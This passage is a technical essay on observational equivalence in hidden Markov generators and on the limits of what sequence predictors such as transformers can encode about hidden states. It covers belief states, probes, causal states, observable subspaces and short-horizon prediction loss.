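# Observational equivalence and the limits on what a sequence predictor can encode

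## Hidden states, sequence predictors and two kinds of representation

Two mechanisms are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible sequence of observations. Someone who sees only their output cannot tell them apart, even if one has five internal states and the other has five thousand. Two states of a single mechanism are also observationally equivalent if every possible sequence of later observations has the same probability from either state.

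The idea bears directly on neural networks that learn by predicting sequences. A language model trains on text, which has causes outside it, such as a writer's plan, the pieces on a game board or the streets of a city. The network receives only tokens, which are the words, fragments of words, letters or moves that make up its input. Many researchers want to find out whether such a network nevertheless builds an internal record of those causes, often called a "world model". A simpler, underlying question is what a predictor could encode about the difference between two hidden states that yield the same observations.

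When two hidden states are completely observationally equivalent, a sequence predictor cannot learn the difference between them from observations. In most cases, the equivalence is only partial. A hidden difference can leave a clear trace in the tokens and still not help predict the next ones. A predictor could encode such a difference but would not need to.

### Generators and belief states

A generator is the mechanism that produces the token sequences. Its hidden state is its condition at a given moment, which affects or accompanies the tokens but that an observer does not see. A sequence predictor is any system that reads the tokens so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. This definition concerns only input and output, so both a lookup table and a neural network can qualify.

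The usual formal model of a generator is the hidden Markov model. At each step, it emits a token and moves to a hidden state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) represents such a model with one matrix per token. In the matrix T(*x*) for token *x*, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a model in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*.

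An observer who has all these matrices still does not know which state the machine is in. What the observer can have is a belief state: a probability for each hidden state, given the tokens so far. Write it as a row of numbers *b*. When a token *x* arrives, the new belief state is

b′ = bT(x) / (bT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The top line gives each state the probability that the machine emitted *x* and ended up there. The bottom line adds those numbers up, so that dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to one. That sum is also the probability that the observer should have given to *x* before seeing it, which means that next-token predictions fall out of the same arithmetic.

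Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1). An observer who arrives mid-stream assigns probability one third to each of the three states. Suppose the first token is 1. The state that always emits 1 would certainly have produced it, the random state would have produced it half the time, and the state that always emits 0 never would. The observer therefore gives probability two thirds to the random digit coming next and one third to the fixed 0. If the next token is 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 become equally likely to come next. The observer has now ruled out the random state, but the next-token forecast is fifty-fifty, as it was before any token arrived, so different beliefs about the state can give the same next-token forecast.

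The example also separates two tasks that are easy to confuse, learning how the generator works and inferring its current state from the observed tokens. Shai and colleagues stress that even an observer who knows the mechanism perfectly still has to infer the state.

### The copy process and a richer machine behind it

A smaller example, the copy process, is easier to use in the arguments about what a predictor must keep. It generates blocks of three tokens. The first is a or b, chosen by a fair coin flip, the second is always x, and the third repeats the first. A typical stretch is a x a, b x b, a x a. The predictor's input includes its position in the block, so it doesn't need to infer where a block begins.

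Five hidden states are enough to generate this. Each row below gives one nonzero entry of the matrices T(a), T(b) and T(x).

| Current state | Token | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | A1 | 1/2 |
| Start | b | B1 | 1/2 |
| A1 | x | A2 | 1 |
| B1 | x | B2 | 1 |
| A2 | a | Start | 1 |
| B2 | b | Start | 1 |

Here the observer always knows the hidden state. After an a at the start of a block, the belief state puts all the probability on A1. After the x, it puts all the probability on A2, and the observer predicts with certainty that the third token will be a. The observer is uncertain only about the next flip.

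A different machine can produce the same tokens. Its hidden state has five parts: the position in the block, the current block's coin, the previous block's coin, the next block's coin (which this machine draws in advance) and a colour, red or green. The machine picks the colour once, by a fair flip at the start, and never uses it. At the end of each block, the current coin becomes the previous one, the next coin becomes the current one, and the machine flips a new next coin. For the first block, it also flips a coin to fill in the previous one. With three positions and two values for each of the other four parts, the machine has 48 hidden states.

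The 48-state machine and the five-state machine are observationally equivalent. Neither can print a string of *m* complete blocks if any block has the wrong form. If every block has the right form, the five-state machine prints the string with probability (1/2)^m, since *m* fair flips have to come out in one particular way. The 48-state machine needs the same outcomes from *m* independent fair flips, and making them earlier does not change the odds. Its colour, its made-up coin from before the first block and the coin it holds in reserve at the end can take any values without changing any token, so summing over those values leaves (1/2)^m. The probability of a string that stops partway through a block has one more factor of 1/2 under both machines.

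Suppose an observer of the richer machine has seen a x a b x b a. The observer knows the position, the current coin (a) and the previous coin (b). The tokens have given no information about the reserve coin or the colour, so the belief state assigns probability 1/4 to each of four hidden states. Further tokens will not reveal the colour. The start of the next block will reveal the reserve coin, but by then the machine will have flipped a new one.

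These extra parts are useless to the predictor for different reasons. Knowing the reserve coin would let someone predict the next block perfectly, but the tokens so far carry no information about it. The tokens completely reveal the previous coin, but it has no bearing on future tokens. The tokens carry no information about the colour, and knowing it would not improve prediction. Hidden information therefore falls into four kinds, depending on whether the tokens carry information about it and whether knowing it would improve prediction.

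### Activations and probes

The predictors in most of the experiments are transformers, the design behind today's language models. At each position in a string, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. The list at position *i* after a given layer is a function of the lists at positions 1 to *i* after the previous layer (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*). A final step turns the list from the last layer into probabilities for the next token. "Activations" is the general word for these intermediate numbers.

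Attention lets later positions in a transformer use what the network computed at earlier ones, so a number computed at one position may affect predictions several tokens later. In the copy process, a transformer could register the coin when it reads the first token and use it only to predict the third. Training adds up the prediction errors at all positions, so an error in predicting the third token can change what the network computes at the first.

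Activations don't come labeled with what they represent, so researchers look for a quantity such as "belief about the coin" by training a probe, a small model that reads the quantity from the activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, note that the probe is typically linear and sometimes a tiny neural network. Shai and colleagues used a linear probe. They ran their transformer on every possible input, calculated the correct belief state for each from the update rule, and then fitted a single weighted sum of activations (plus a constant) to match those belief states as closely as possible across all inputs.

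A probe's result depends on its target. In the 48-state machine, a probe for the colour can only guess between red and green. A probe for the *belief* about the colour would succeed on any network, even an untrained one, because its target is always one half. Both success and failure therefore need interpreting.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also give a definition that answers part of the opening question. They distinguish the world, the observation function that turns it into data, and the network that reads the data. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a living room, the camera is the observation function, and the world model is a simplified floor plan that can be read off the activations. A network contains a world model if some simple function of the world gives the same result as observing the world, running the first part of the network on the data, and applying a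 simple function to the activations. If two states of the world produce the same data, the world model therefore has the same value for both. Two runs of the richer copy machine that differ only in colour send identical tokens into the network and produce identical activations, so no probe can tell them apart, however the network is trained.

The definition leaves open which of the remaining distinctions a network will keep.

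### Pragmatic and detached representation

We call an internal encoding *pragmatic* if it keeps only the distinctions that the network's task requires, and an encoding of the world's state *detached* if it keeps distinctions whether or not the task requires them.

After a x a b x b a, a predictor with a pragmatic encoding encodes the position in the block and the current a, but no longer the b from the previous block. A predictor with a detached encoding might still encode that b and the a from the block before it. Even a detached encoding cannot include the colour, because the tokens never carried that information. Both predictors give the same probabilities at every step, so no test of their predictions on this process can distinguish them. To do that, researchers have to examine the network's internal states or give it a different task.

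What a predictor needs to represent depends on the task and how far ahead it must predict. Immediately after the first token of a block, the next token is x whatever the coin was. Predicting only the next token therefore doesn't require the coin at that point, but predicting the next two does. Rofin and colleagues adopt the strictest version, calling a feature "NTP-useless" (for next-token prediction) if some optimal next-token predictor does not compute it. By that standard, the coin is useless at the first position and useful at the second.

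Published work on neural networks draws similar lines under other names. The closest pair comes from Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, who borrow the theory of state abstraction from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts and collects rewards. An abstraction lumps states together. Theirs run from general to goal-oriented:

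- The most general kind lumps two states only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same lumps, so that one can still predict what will happen.
- A coarser kind preserves only the long-run value of each action.
- The coarsest preserves only which action is best.

They give the example of a text about objects in boxes. A reader could record where each object is, or only how many objects each box holds. The counts are enough to answer questions about how many objects there are, but not to work out what the boxes will contain after someone moves a particular object, such as a key.

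Goal-oriented abstractions closely match "pragmatic" representations, but the most general abstraction is a looser match for a detached one. In the copy process, even the most general abstraction may drop the previous coin, since that coin affects no later token, whereas a detached encoding may retain it. The distinction is even less clear for a pure sequence predictor, because its task is to predict what comes next. Li, Cao and Cheung add that an experiment can distinguish the kinds of encoding only if the task makes them differ, and this condition applies here unchanged. If the task needs nearly the whole state of the world, finding that state in the activations is no evidence that the network would have kept it had the task not needed it.

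Pragmatic encodings can also be built explicitly. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes programs that condense an agent's running record of a text game into a few fields. For a household task of finding an object and putting it somewhere, the fields hold the agent's location, the places already searched, the target location, what the agent is carrying and the phase of the task. The program keeps what the task requires from each observation and discards the rest. Other tasks led to different fields, as expected if the task determines what is worth keeping.

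Other papers draw a related contrast in more philosophical terms. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts a realist view, on which a world model should correspond to reality, with a pragmatist one, on which it should capture the differences that matter for the system's goals. On the pragmatist view, a bat's and a bee's models agree where their ways of life overlap, and neither is more correct. Realists and pragmatists disagree about what makes a representation good, but they could agree on whether a given network has kept the previous coin, which is a matter of fact. *From task structures to world models* (2023) separates the "instrumental" knowledge of language models, which is the ability to do certain things, from the "worldly" knowledge that people have, and asks how far instrumental knowledge incorporates world models. Definitions of "world model" also differ in whether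 they refer to an agent's tasks. One definition in the newsletter essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* requires a representation to preserve causal structure only "as far as is necessitated by the tasks an agent needs to perform", while another in the same essay has no such clause.

The word "detached" has an older use in the study of animal minds, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Gärdenfors (1995), in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, calls a representation cued if it stands for something in the current situation or if something in a recent situation triggered it. A cat that hears a crunching sound in the closet and expects a mouse has a cued representation. A representation is detached if it stands for something that is not present and nothing recent triggered it. His example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the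 leaves and comes back to fish for termites, which is hard to explain unless the animal had the stick in mind before making it. Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, widen the term slightly to include a representation of something present, if the representation could have been active without it. They allow that the subject might be "an organism or possibly a computer".

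For Gärdenfors, detachment is independence from the situation, whereas in the sense defined above it is independence from the task. A representation can be detached in either sense without being detached in the other. The chimpanzee's stick is absent from the scene but needed for the task, so a purely pragmatic encoding would include it. If a network still registers the previous coin of the copy process, that record is cued on Gärdenfors's account, because a recent token triggered it and he counts delayed responses as cued, but it is not useful for the task.

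They come closest when the task changes. Gärdenfors proposes testing for an inner map by seeing whether an animal takes a shortcut once an obstacle is gone. While the obstacle was there, the animal's usual route did not depend on the layout of the ground behind the obstacle. An animal that takes the shortcut immediately, without exploring, must have kept more of the layout than its usual route required.

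## Proofs about which hidden states no observer can tell apart

The richer copy machine stores a coin from the previous block, which a predictor could remember but doesn't need, and a colour, which no predictor could learn. Both facts follow from general proofs about three relations. These are easy to confuse because people call both whole machines and single states "observationally equivalent".

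Observationally equivalent generators have the *same output*, and observationally equivalent states of one generator have the *same future*. Two states have the *same past* if the probability of each possible history is the same whether the machine is now in one state or the other.

In the richer copy machine, two states that differ only in the previous coin have the same future but different pasts. Two states that differ only in the coin held in reserve have the same past but different futures, while two that differ only in colour have the same past and the same future.

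Only a shared past makes a difference between states impossible to encode. Write r and r′ for two states with the same past, and x for the tokens so far. In Bayes's rule the factors P(x | r) and P(x | r′) are equal and cancel, which leaves

P(r | x) / P(r′ | x) = P(r) / P(r′)

The odds between the two states stay the same whatever tokens arrive. If the two states share a future, a predictor can merge them without losing accuracy, but it can also keep them separate.

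Knowing that two generators have the same output doesn't settle either question about their states. The five-state and 48-state copy machines have the same output, and an observer can still read the previous coin from the larger machine's tokens. But no observer can learn which of the two machines is running. One big machine could flip a coin at the start to pick one of the two, then run it. The choice would be part of its hidden state, but any sequence of past tokens would be equally likely under either choice. Training doesn't help, since every possible training set is equally likely to come from either machine.

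In *Hidden Markov processes in the context of symbolic dynamics*, Boyle and Petersen (2009) describe someone who flips a coin repeatedly and reports only whether each flip differs from the one before. A coin that lands heads with probability p and a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − p produce the same distribution of reports, because swapping heads and tails throughout changes none of the comparisons.

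Suppose that p is 0.7. An observer with a long record can sort the flips into a common kind and a rare kind. This helps with prediction, because the next flip is a change with probability 0.3 after a common flip and 0.7 after a rare one. So a network trained on the reports could well encode the kind of the latest flip. A researcher who believes that the coin favours heads will label the common kind "heads", and one who believes it favours tails will label it "tails". Their probes will do equally well on the same activations, because both detect the same distinction in the network and differ only in the names the researchers chose.

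### Why activations carry no more than the history

The cancellation in Bayes's rule applies to an ideal observer, and extending it to a neural network takes one more step. That step uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a known fact has none. The mutual information I(S;X) is the average drop in the entropy of S when someone learns X. A vertical bar marks what that person already knows, so I(S;A|X) is the average information A adds about S for someone who already knows X.

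Let S be the hidden state at some moment, X the tokens so far and A the network's activations. The network computes A from X, and perhaps adds some random noise of its own. Once X is fixed, nothing about the machine's hidden state can affect the activations, so I(S;A|X) = 0. Now split the information that X and A jointly carry about S in two ways:

I(S;X) + I(S;A|X) = I(S;A) + I(S;X|A)

Dropping the zero term and rearranging gives

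I(S;A) = I(S;X) − I(S;X|A) ≤ I(S;X)

since mutual information is never negative. This is the data-processing inequality. A network can lose information about the hidden state but cannot create any. The amount lost, I(S;X|A), is what the history would still tell someone who already had the activations. If nothing is lost, the activations determine the belief state.

A stronger result holds for two states with the same past. The probability of any particular activations A, given state r, is the sum over histories x of P(A | x)P(x | r). A bigger network or a longer training run changes P(A | x), but that factor is the same for both states, and so is P(x | r). The activations therefore have the same distribution in either state, and a probe cannot distinguish the two states. A network could contain a unit that settles at random on one of two values, which a researcher could name red and green,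 but the unit would match the machine's colour half the time.

The argument assumes that the weights carry no information about this particular run of the machine, which can fail in practice. If the training data included a note of the run's colour, the weights would be a second source of information, and the history alone would no longer limit what the predictor can encode. In the usual set-up, the training strings come from separate runs, so the weights hold information about how the generator works but not about its current state.

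### The least that a long-run predictor must distinguish

The data-processing inequality sets an upper bound on what a network can encode. A network that predicts well must also encode some minimum, and the oldest version of this lower bound comes from automata theory.

Two strings are equivalent with respect to a set of strings if adding the same continuation to both always gives two strings in the set or two strings outside it. The set could be, for example, all the strings that the copy process can print, including those that stop partway through a block. The Myhill-Nerode theorem is about machines that check whether a string belongs to the set. Such a machine reads one token at a time, is always in exactly one of finitely many states, and accepts or rejects the string based on the state it ends in. The theorem states that such a machine exists exactly when there are finitely many equivalence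 classes, and that the smallest one has one state per class.

Any two strings from different classes have a continuation on which the correct verdicts differ. If both strings led to the same state, the machine would give the same verdict for both on that continuation, and would be wrong for at least one of them. The machine therefore needs at least one state per class. One state per class is also enough, because the classes themselves can serve as the states. Adding the same token to equivalent strings produces equivalent strings, so the current class and the next token determine the next class.

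The copy process has six classes. Five correspond to the states of the small machine, and the sixth contains every string that has already broken the pattern, such as a x b. A checker never needs the other 43 states of the richer machine. (Researchers who test networks on games and maps have since built metrics from this theorem.)

The Myhill-Nerode theorem deals only with which continuations are possible. A predictor also has to get their probabilities right, and the corresponding classes are then causal states, which Crutchfield and Young introduced and Shalizi and Crutchfield later developed. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues, 2010) defines them by grouping all histories that give the same distribution over the whole future. Someone who knows the causal state can forget the history that led to it and predict just as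 well.

No grouping of histories coarser than the causal states predicts the future as well as the full history does. Suppose some other summary of the history predicts the whole future as well as the history itself. Two histories with the same summary must then have the same distribution over futures, so they belong to the same causal state. The summary therefore determines the causal state and has at least as much entropy.

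Crutchfield and colleagues illustrate this with the Golden Mean process, which produces 0s and 1s but never two 0s in a row. In the version they calculate, 0 and 1 are equally likely after a 1, and a 1 always follows a 0. The process has two causal states, one for each value of the last token, and their entropy is 0.918 bits. A three-state machine can generate the same process while also tracking whether the latest 1 followed another 1. Its states have an entropy of 1.585 bits, but the extra two-thirds of a bit does not improve prediction.

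The lower bound applies to a network that has to forecast the entire future from the activations it already has. For a transformer, these are the activations at every position so far, since later positions can attend to them. If the network's forecasts are optimal, its activations must determine the causal state. A network that only has to predict the next token can do so with less information.

### Differences that no prediction can reveal

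Grouping histories works for any process, but it doesn't directly show which differences between *beliefs* matter. If the generator has finitely many hidden states, we can identify those differences directly with linear algebra.

Write w for any sequence of tokens, and T(w) for the product of the matrices for its tokens, in order. The column T(w)**1** lists, for each hidden state, the probability that w comes next. An observer with belief state b therefore gives w the probability bT(w)**1**. Two beliefs b and b′ lead to the same predictions about everything exactly when

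(b − b′)T(w)**1** = 0 for every w

The vectors T(w)**1** span a space often called the observable subspace, and a difference between two beliefs is invisible to an observer if it is orthogonal to that space. With n hidden states, sequences of more than n − 1 tokens add no new directions, so a computer can check for this in finite time. *Equivalence and Reduction of Hidden Markov Models* (Balasubramanian, 1993) gave a polynomial-time test for whether two starting beliefs are equivalent.

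A small example shows how much structure can disappear. A machine has two hidden states and stays in its current one with some probability, say 0.99. In both states it prints 0 or 1 by a fair flip. Each token's matrix is then half the matrix P of transition probabilities. Each row of P sums to one, so P**1** = **1**, and for a sequence of k tokens

bT(w)**1** = b(P/2)^k **1** = (1/2)^k

whatever the belief b. The observable subspace is the single line through **1**. Any two beliefs sum to one, so their difference sums to zero and is orthogonal to that line. The machine has the same output as a single coin. Its hidden state lasts for a hundred steps on average, and a researcher who could see it might think it the most obvious fact about the machine, but it leaves no trace in the tokens. Changing 0.99 to any other number makes no difference.

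The richer copy machine has 48 states, which give 48 dimensions. Its future depends only on the position, the current coin and the next coin, which have 12 combinations. For each combination, there is a sequence of at most four tokens that the machine can print only from that combination, so the observable subspace has 12 dimensions. An observer cannot detect any difference in colour or in the previous coin.

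However, an observer's beliefs cannot vary freely even within those 12 dimensions, because no history favours one value of the reserve coin over the other. After at least one full block, an observer can hold only ten different beliefs. Two are possible at the start of a block, when the observer knows the previous coin but not the current one, and four are possible at each of the other positions. The previous coin does not affect future output, and ignoring it leaves five beliefs. *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series* (Jaeger, 2000) defines the dimension of a process as the number of linearly independent future distributions that its histories produce. The copy process has dimension five, whichever machine generates it.

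### How to tell whether two generators have the same output

Comparing the probabilities that two generators give to a few strings can sometimes establish that they agree on all strings. Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, showed this for a chain with four states in which the observer sees 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two. If the chain satisfies certain inequalities, the probabilities of eight strings (0, 00, 000, 010, 0000, 0010, 0100 and 0110) determine the probability of every other string. A recurrence gives the probabilities of longer strings from those of shorter ones, using coefficients that the eight probabilities determine.

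The general problem took much longer to solve. Balasubramanian describes Gilbert's 1959 answer as more general but still partial. In 1965, Heller described the relevant class of processes with category theory and algebra, and according to Jaeger, later work took up this approach. Ito, Amari and Kobayashi then solved the problem completely with linear algebra in *Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom* (1992). *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources* says the solution took almost 40 years. Balasubramanian notes that the algorithm of Ito and colleagues takes time exponential in the size of the chain, and offers a polynomial-time algorithm that also covers machines whose states emit tokens at random.

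The test for beliefs can also compare two generators. Side by side, they can be treated as one machine that never crosses from one half to the other, and each generator's starting belief becomes a belief about this combined machine. The generators have the same output exactly when the difference between those two beliefs is orthogonal to the combined machine's observable subspace. For the five-state and 48-state copy machines, the combined machine has 53 states, so agreement on every string of up to 52 tokens would prove agreement on strings of any length.

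An observer cannot tell from the tokens whether the smallest generator is the true one. They may prefer the five-state machine because it is simpler, but both machines fit every possible observation equally well. The smallest description may not even have hidden states in the ordinary sense. Balasubramanian and Jaeger both allow negative numbers where a hidden Markov model has probabilities, as long as the probabilities of the token strings are correct. This lets Balasubramanian reduce any hidden Markov model to a smallest form that is essentially unique. Jaeger shows that some processes with a small description of this kind need arbitrarily large hidden Markov models, and that others have no hidden Markov model. The tokens therefore determine all the predictions and a compact way of calculating them, but not a list of hidden states.

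Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate hidden Markov models, because no data can distinguish transition matrices that produce the same observed behaviour. *Information Geometry Approach to Parameter Estimation in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) therefore treats such matrices as equivalent before setting up the parameters to estimate.

### Four parts of the hidden information

A difference between hidden states is *recoverable* if the tokens so far carry information about it. A recoverable difference is *needed* if it changes the optimal prediction within a stated horizon, the number of future tokens compared. Here the horizon is unlimited.

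Entropy gives each kind of hidden information an exact size. Let S be the hidden state, X the past tokens, F the future tokens and C the causal state. Learning the past reduces the uncertainty about S by I(S;X) and leaves H(S|X). Each of these splits in two. Since the past determines C, the information in the past consists of the part already in C and whatever the past adds to it:

I(S;X) = I(S;C) + I(S;X|C)

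The remaining uncertainty consists of what the future will reveal and what it never will:

H(S|X) = I(S;F|X) + H(S|X,F)

Adding the two lines gives

H(S) = I(S;C) + I(S;X|C) + I(S;F|X) + H(S|X,F)

In the richer copy machine, each term is one bit just after the first token of a block. This assumes at least one full block has come before, so the previous coin has appeared in the tokens. The position is known, and the other four parts of the state are independent fair coins, so H(S) is 4 bits.

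| Term | Kind of hidden information | Part of the copy machine |
|---|---|---|
| I(S;C) | In the tokens so far and useful for prediction | Current coin |
| I(S;X\|C) | In the tokens so far but useless for prediction | Previous coin |
| I(S;F\|X) | Useful for prediction but not in the tokens so far | Next coin |
| H(S\|X,F) | Not in the tokens, past or future | Colour |

The split depends on when it is measured. One token earlier, the machine had already fixed the current coin's value but hadn't printed it, so I(S;F|X) was 2 bits and I(S;C) was zero. Each coin starts in the third term of the table, moves to the first when the machine prints it, and moves to the second when its block ends.

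These terms limit what a network that forecasts the whole future optimally can encode about the hidden state. Its activations determine the causal state, so they carry at least I(S;C) bits about the hidden state. By the data-processing inequality, they carry at most I(S;C) + I(S;X|C) bits. In the example, that is between one and two bits out of four. A network with a purely pragmatic encoding would be at the bottom of the range and one with a fully detached encoding at the top. The two differ by I(S;X|C) bits, so the condition from Li, Cao and Cheung that the task must make the encodings differ requires this term to be nonzero here.

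Crutchfield and colleagues call the last two terms *oracular information*, I(S;F|X), because only an oracle could supply it in advance, and *gauge information*, H(S|X,F), after the quantities in physics that depend on the choice of description and have no observable effect. They divide the information in the past differently, into what the past shares with the future and what the hidden state retains from the past but doesn't pass on to the future, but the total is the same.

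An observer who is told the copy machine's colour once knows it for good, but one who is told the reserve coin has an advantage only until the machine draws another. Crutchfield and colleagues prove that oracular information appears only in machines where the same state and token can lead to different next states, as happens when the copy machine flips a fresh coin that it has yet to print. They also build versions of the Golden Mean process. In one, every history leaves two states equally likely, which gives one bit of gauge information and no oracular information. Another has one bit of gauge information and a third of a bit of oracular information.

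Oracular information also affects which machine counts as the natural explanation of a process. Some machines that contain it are smaller than the machine built from causal states, which can make them look like better explanations. Crutchfield and colleagues object that an observer can't tell from the history alone which state such a machine is in. A predictor without an oracle has to track a distribution over the states, and they argue that these distributions match the causal states one to one, which removes the size advantage. The one-to-one match fails for the richer copy machine, where distributions that differ only over the previous coin belong to the same causal state. The objection still holds, because this mismatch only gives the predictor more to track. A network may therefore need a large internal state to predict tokens that a small machine generates.

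### What breaks an equivalence

All of these results hold for a fixed stream of observations. Suppose the copy machine has a lamp that shows its colour correctly 60 percent of the time, with independent errors at each step. An observer who also sees the lamp has a separate matrix for each combination of token and lamp reading, and the old matrix for a token is the sum of its new ones. The new observable subspace therefore contains the old one. One lamp reading carries 0.03 bits about the colour, but the colour never changes, so the observer can combine readings, and a majority vote over 100 of them is wrong about one time in fifty. If the observer must also predict the lamp readings, the colour becomes useful for prediction.

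Actions can have the same effect. For example, a button could make a green machine print the opposite of its coin as the third token and do nothing to a red one. Two states would then be equivalent only if they responded alike to every sequence of presses. A single press would reveal the colour, so the observer could predict what later presses would do. A network trained only on records without presses would not benefit from the button, because those records are unchanged.

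A network can still learn the wrong effect of a press from records that include presses. Suppose the operator sees the colour and presses the button only on green machines. Every recorded press then comes before a reversed coin, and a network that learns "a press reverses the coin" predicts the records perfectly but is wrong about any red machine whose button someone else presses. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, set out when a prediction that takes an action into account also gives the effect of choosing that action. Each action must have some chance of occurring in each state, and either the actions must be random or no unmeasured factor may influence both the action and its result. An operator who decides whether to press by looking at the colour violates both requirements.

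The failure can be shown exactly in a linear system whose next state is Az + Ba plus noise, where z is the current state and a the action. If whoever collected the data always chose a = Kz, the data depend only on the combined effect (A + BK)z. For any wrong matrix B′, setting A′ = A + (B − B′)K then gives a pair A′ and B′ that fits the data just as well as A and B. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for systems of this form with Gaussian states, a network that minimises its prediction error recovers both the states and the effects of actions if the actions still vary in every direction once the state is fixed and the true state variables are easier to predict than any nonlinear function of them. If the actions vary only slightly in some direction, a network with a small training error can still have a much larger error in predicting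 what an untried action would do.

Their theorem assumes that each observation already contains the whole state in scrambled form, whereas in the hidden colour problem the information is missing altogether. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) studies a related kind of scrambling. In its motivating example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball, and the network receives only the images and the robot's actions. Images alone generally don't identify the three positions as the right variables, because many other sets of three numbers would describe the scene equally well. If each action directly affects only a few of the variables, or each variable depends on only a few earlier ones, then, under further conditions, the network can recover the positions by selecting the sparsest pattern of influences that fits. Some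 patterns of influence still leave certain variables mixed together.

Even in the successful cases, some different representations of the state remain indistinguishable. Zhang and colleagues recover the state only up to a rotation or reflection of its coordinates. Kori and Russo point out that two models of a tabletop scene with a red and a blue block can store the blocks in opposite slots and still agree on every prediction and decision, if the effects of their actions are swapped to match.

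## Proofs about short horizons: differences that show only in later tokens

The proofs about observational equivalence compare states over the whole future. A sequence predictor usually trains on one token at a time, and two states can match on the next token, or on the next fifty, and differ only after that. Even if the later tokens fully reveal the difference, it may barely affect the training loss, which is the predictor's average error over all positions.

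### How differences appear as the horizon grows

Two beliefs b and b′ are equivalent at horizon k if they give the same probability to every sequence of at most k tokens:

(b − b′)T(w)**1** = 0 for every w of length k or less

Equivalence at horizon k uses the earlier test, but only with sequences w of at most k tokens. V(k) is the space spanned by the vectors T(w)**1** for these sequences. At horizon 0, w is empty, so V(0) is the line through **1** and all beliefs are equivalent. As k rises, V(k) grows and more beliefs become distinguishable, until V(k) is the whole observable subspace.

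Once V(k) stops growing, it never grows again. A sequence of k + 1 tokens is one token x followed by a sequence of k tokens, so V(k + 1) is spanned by the vector **1** and the products of each matrix T(x) with the vectors in V(k). If V(k + 1) equals V(k), the next step applies the same matrices to the same space, so the space stays the same at that step and every later one. The dimension starts at one, rises by at least one per step until it stops, and cannot exceed the number of hidden states, n. It therefore stops rising by k = n − 1.

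Edward Moore proved the corresponding bound for deterministic machines in 1956. In his setting, an experimenter feeds a machine inputs and watches its outputs, and the current state and input determine the next state. If any experiment can distinguish two of the machine's n states, an experiment of at most n − 1 steps can. The bound follows from sorting the states into groups that respond alike to every experiment of k steps. If allowing one more step splits no group, longer experiments won't split any either. The states start in one group and can end in at most n, so the splitting must finish within n − 1 steps.

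In some machines, telling two states apart takes all n − 1 steps. One example has n states in a ring, where every state prints x except the last, which prints y and returns to the first. Whether the machine starts in the first state or the second, it prints x for the next n − 2 tokens. The two runs first differ at token n − 1, when the one that started in the second state prints y.

The copy process reaches its full dimension sooner. It has five states, and V(0) has dimension one, V(1) three and V(2) five. The states that follow a fresh a and a fresh b both produce x next, so they are equivalent at horizon 1. They differ at horizon 2 because the second token is the copy. The start of a block is also equivalent at horizon 1 to an equal mixture of the two states that are about to print a copy, since a and b are equally likely in both cases. These differ at horizon 2 because x always follows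 a fresh coin flip and never follows a copy.

A predictor that gives the exact next-token distribution after *every* history still determines the probability of every future sequence, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) proves a version of this for deterministic machines that specify which tokens may come next. If a model gives positive probability to exactly the allowed tokens after every allowed sequence, it also gives positive probability to exactly the allowed continuations of any length, because a continuation is allowed only if each of its tokens is allowed in turn.

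A perfect next-token predictor for the copy process must therefore use the coin at some point. But trained networks are only approximately right, and an approximate predictor can predict well while ignoring the coin.

### The price of a delayed difference

Suppose the copy process prints m x's instead of one between the coin and its copy, so that a block has m + 2 tokens. The states just after a and just after b are then equivalent at horizon m but differ at horizon m + 1.

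Consider a predictor that knows its position in the block but ignores the coin. It predicts every x with certainty, as it should. At the start of a block it gives a and b equal probability, which is the best that any predictor can do. Only at the copy does it lose anything. There it again gives a and b equal probability, although a predictor that used the coin would be certain, and this costs one bit. Its average excess loss is

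1/(m + 2) bits per token

With m = 1, the predictor loses a third of a bit per token. With m = 98, it loses 0.01 bit.

How large 0.01 bit looks depends on the rest of the source. Here even the ideal predictor loses 0.01 bit per token on the fresh flips, so ignoring the coin doubles the loss. If each x were a fair choice between x and y, the ideal predictor would lose 0.99 bits per token and one that ignored the coin would lose 1.00. A researcher comparing those two losses might conclude that the network had learned nearly everything.

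The small loss also adds up when a network generates text from its own predictions. Over ten blocks, or 1,000 tokens, the excess comes to ten bits, and the chance that the predictor copies all ten coins correctly is 1 in 1,024. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) points out more generally that compressing the next token scores a single step and leaves out the effect of errors over many steps. Multi-token prediction, which Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, is one attempt to change what training scores by predicting further ahead.

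### Why short windows predict well on average

A theorem from Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, extends this arithmetic to nearly any source. It concerns predictors that see only the last ℓ tokens. Their error is the average number of extra bits per token that they lose compared with an optimal predictor that sees the entire past (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions). Let I be the mutual information between the past and future tokens, averaged over time. The best predictor with a window of ℓ tokens then has an average error of at most

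I/ℓ bits per token

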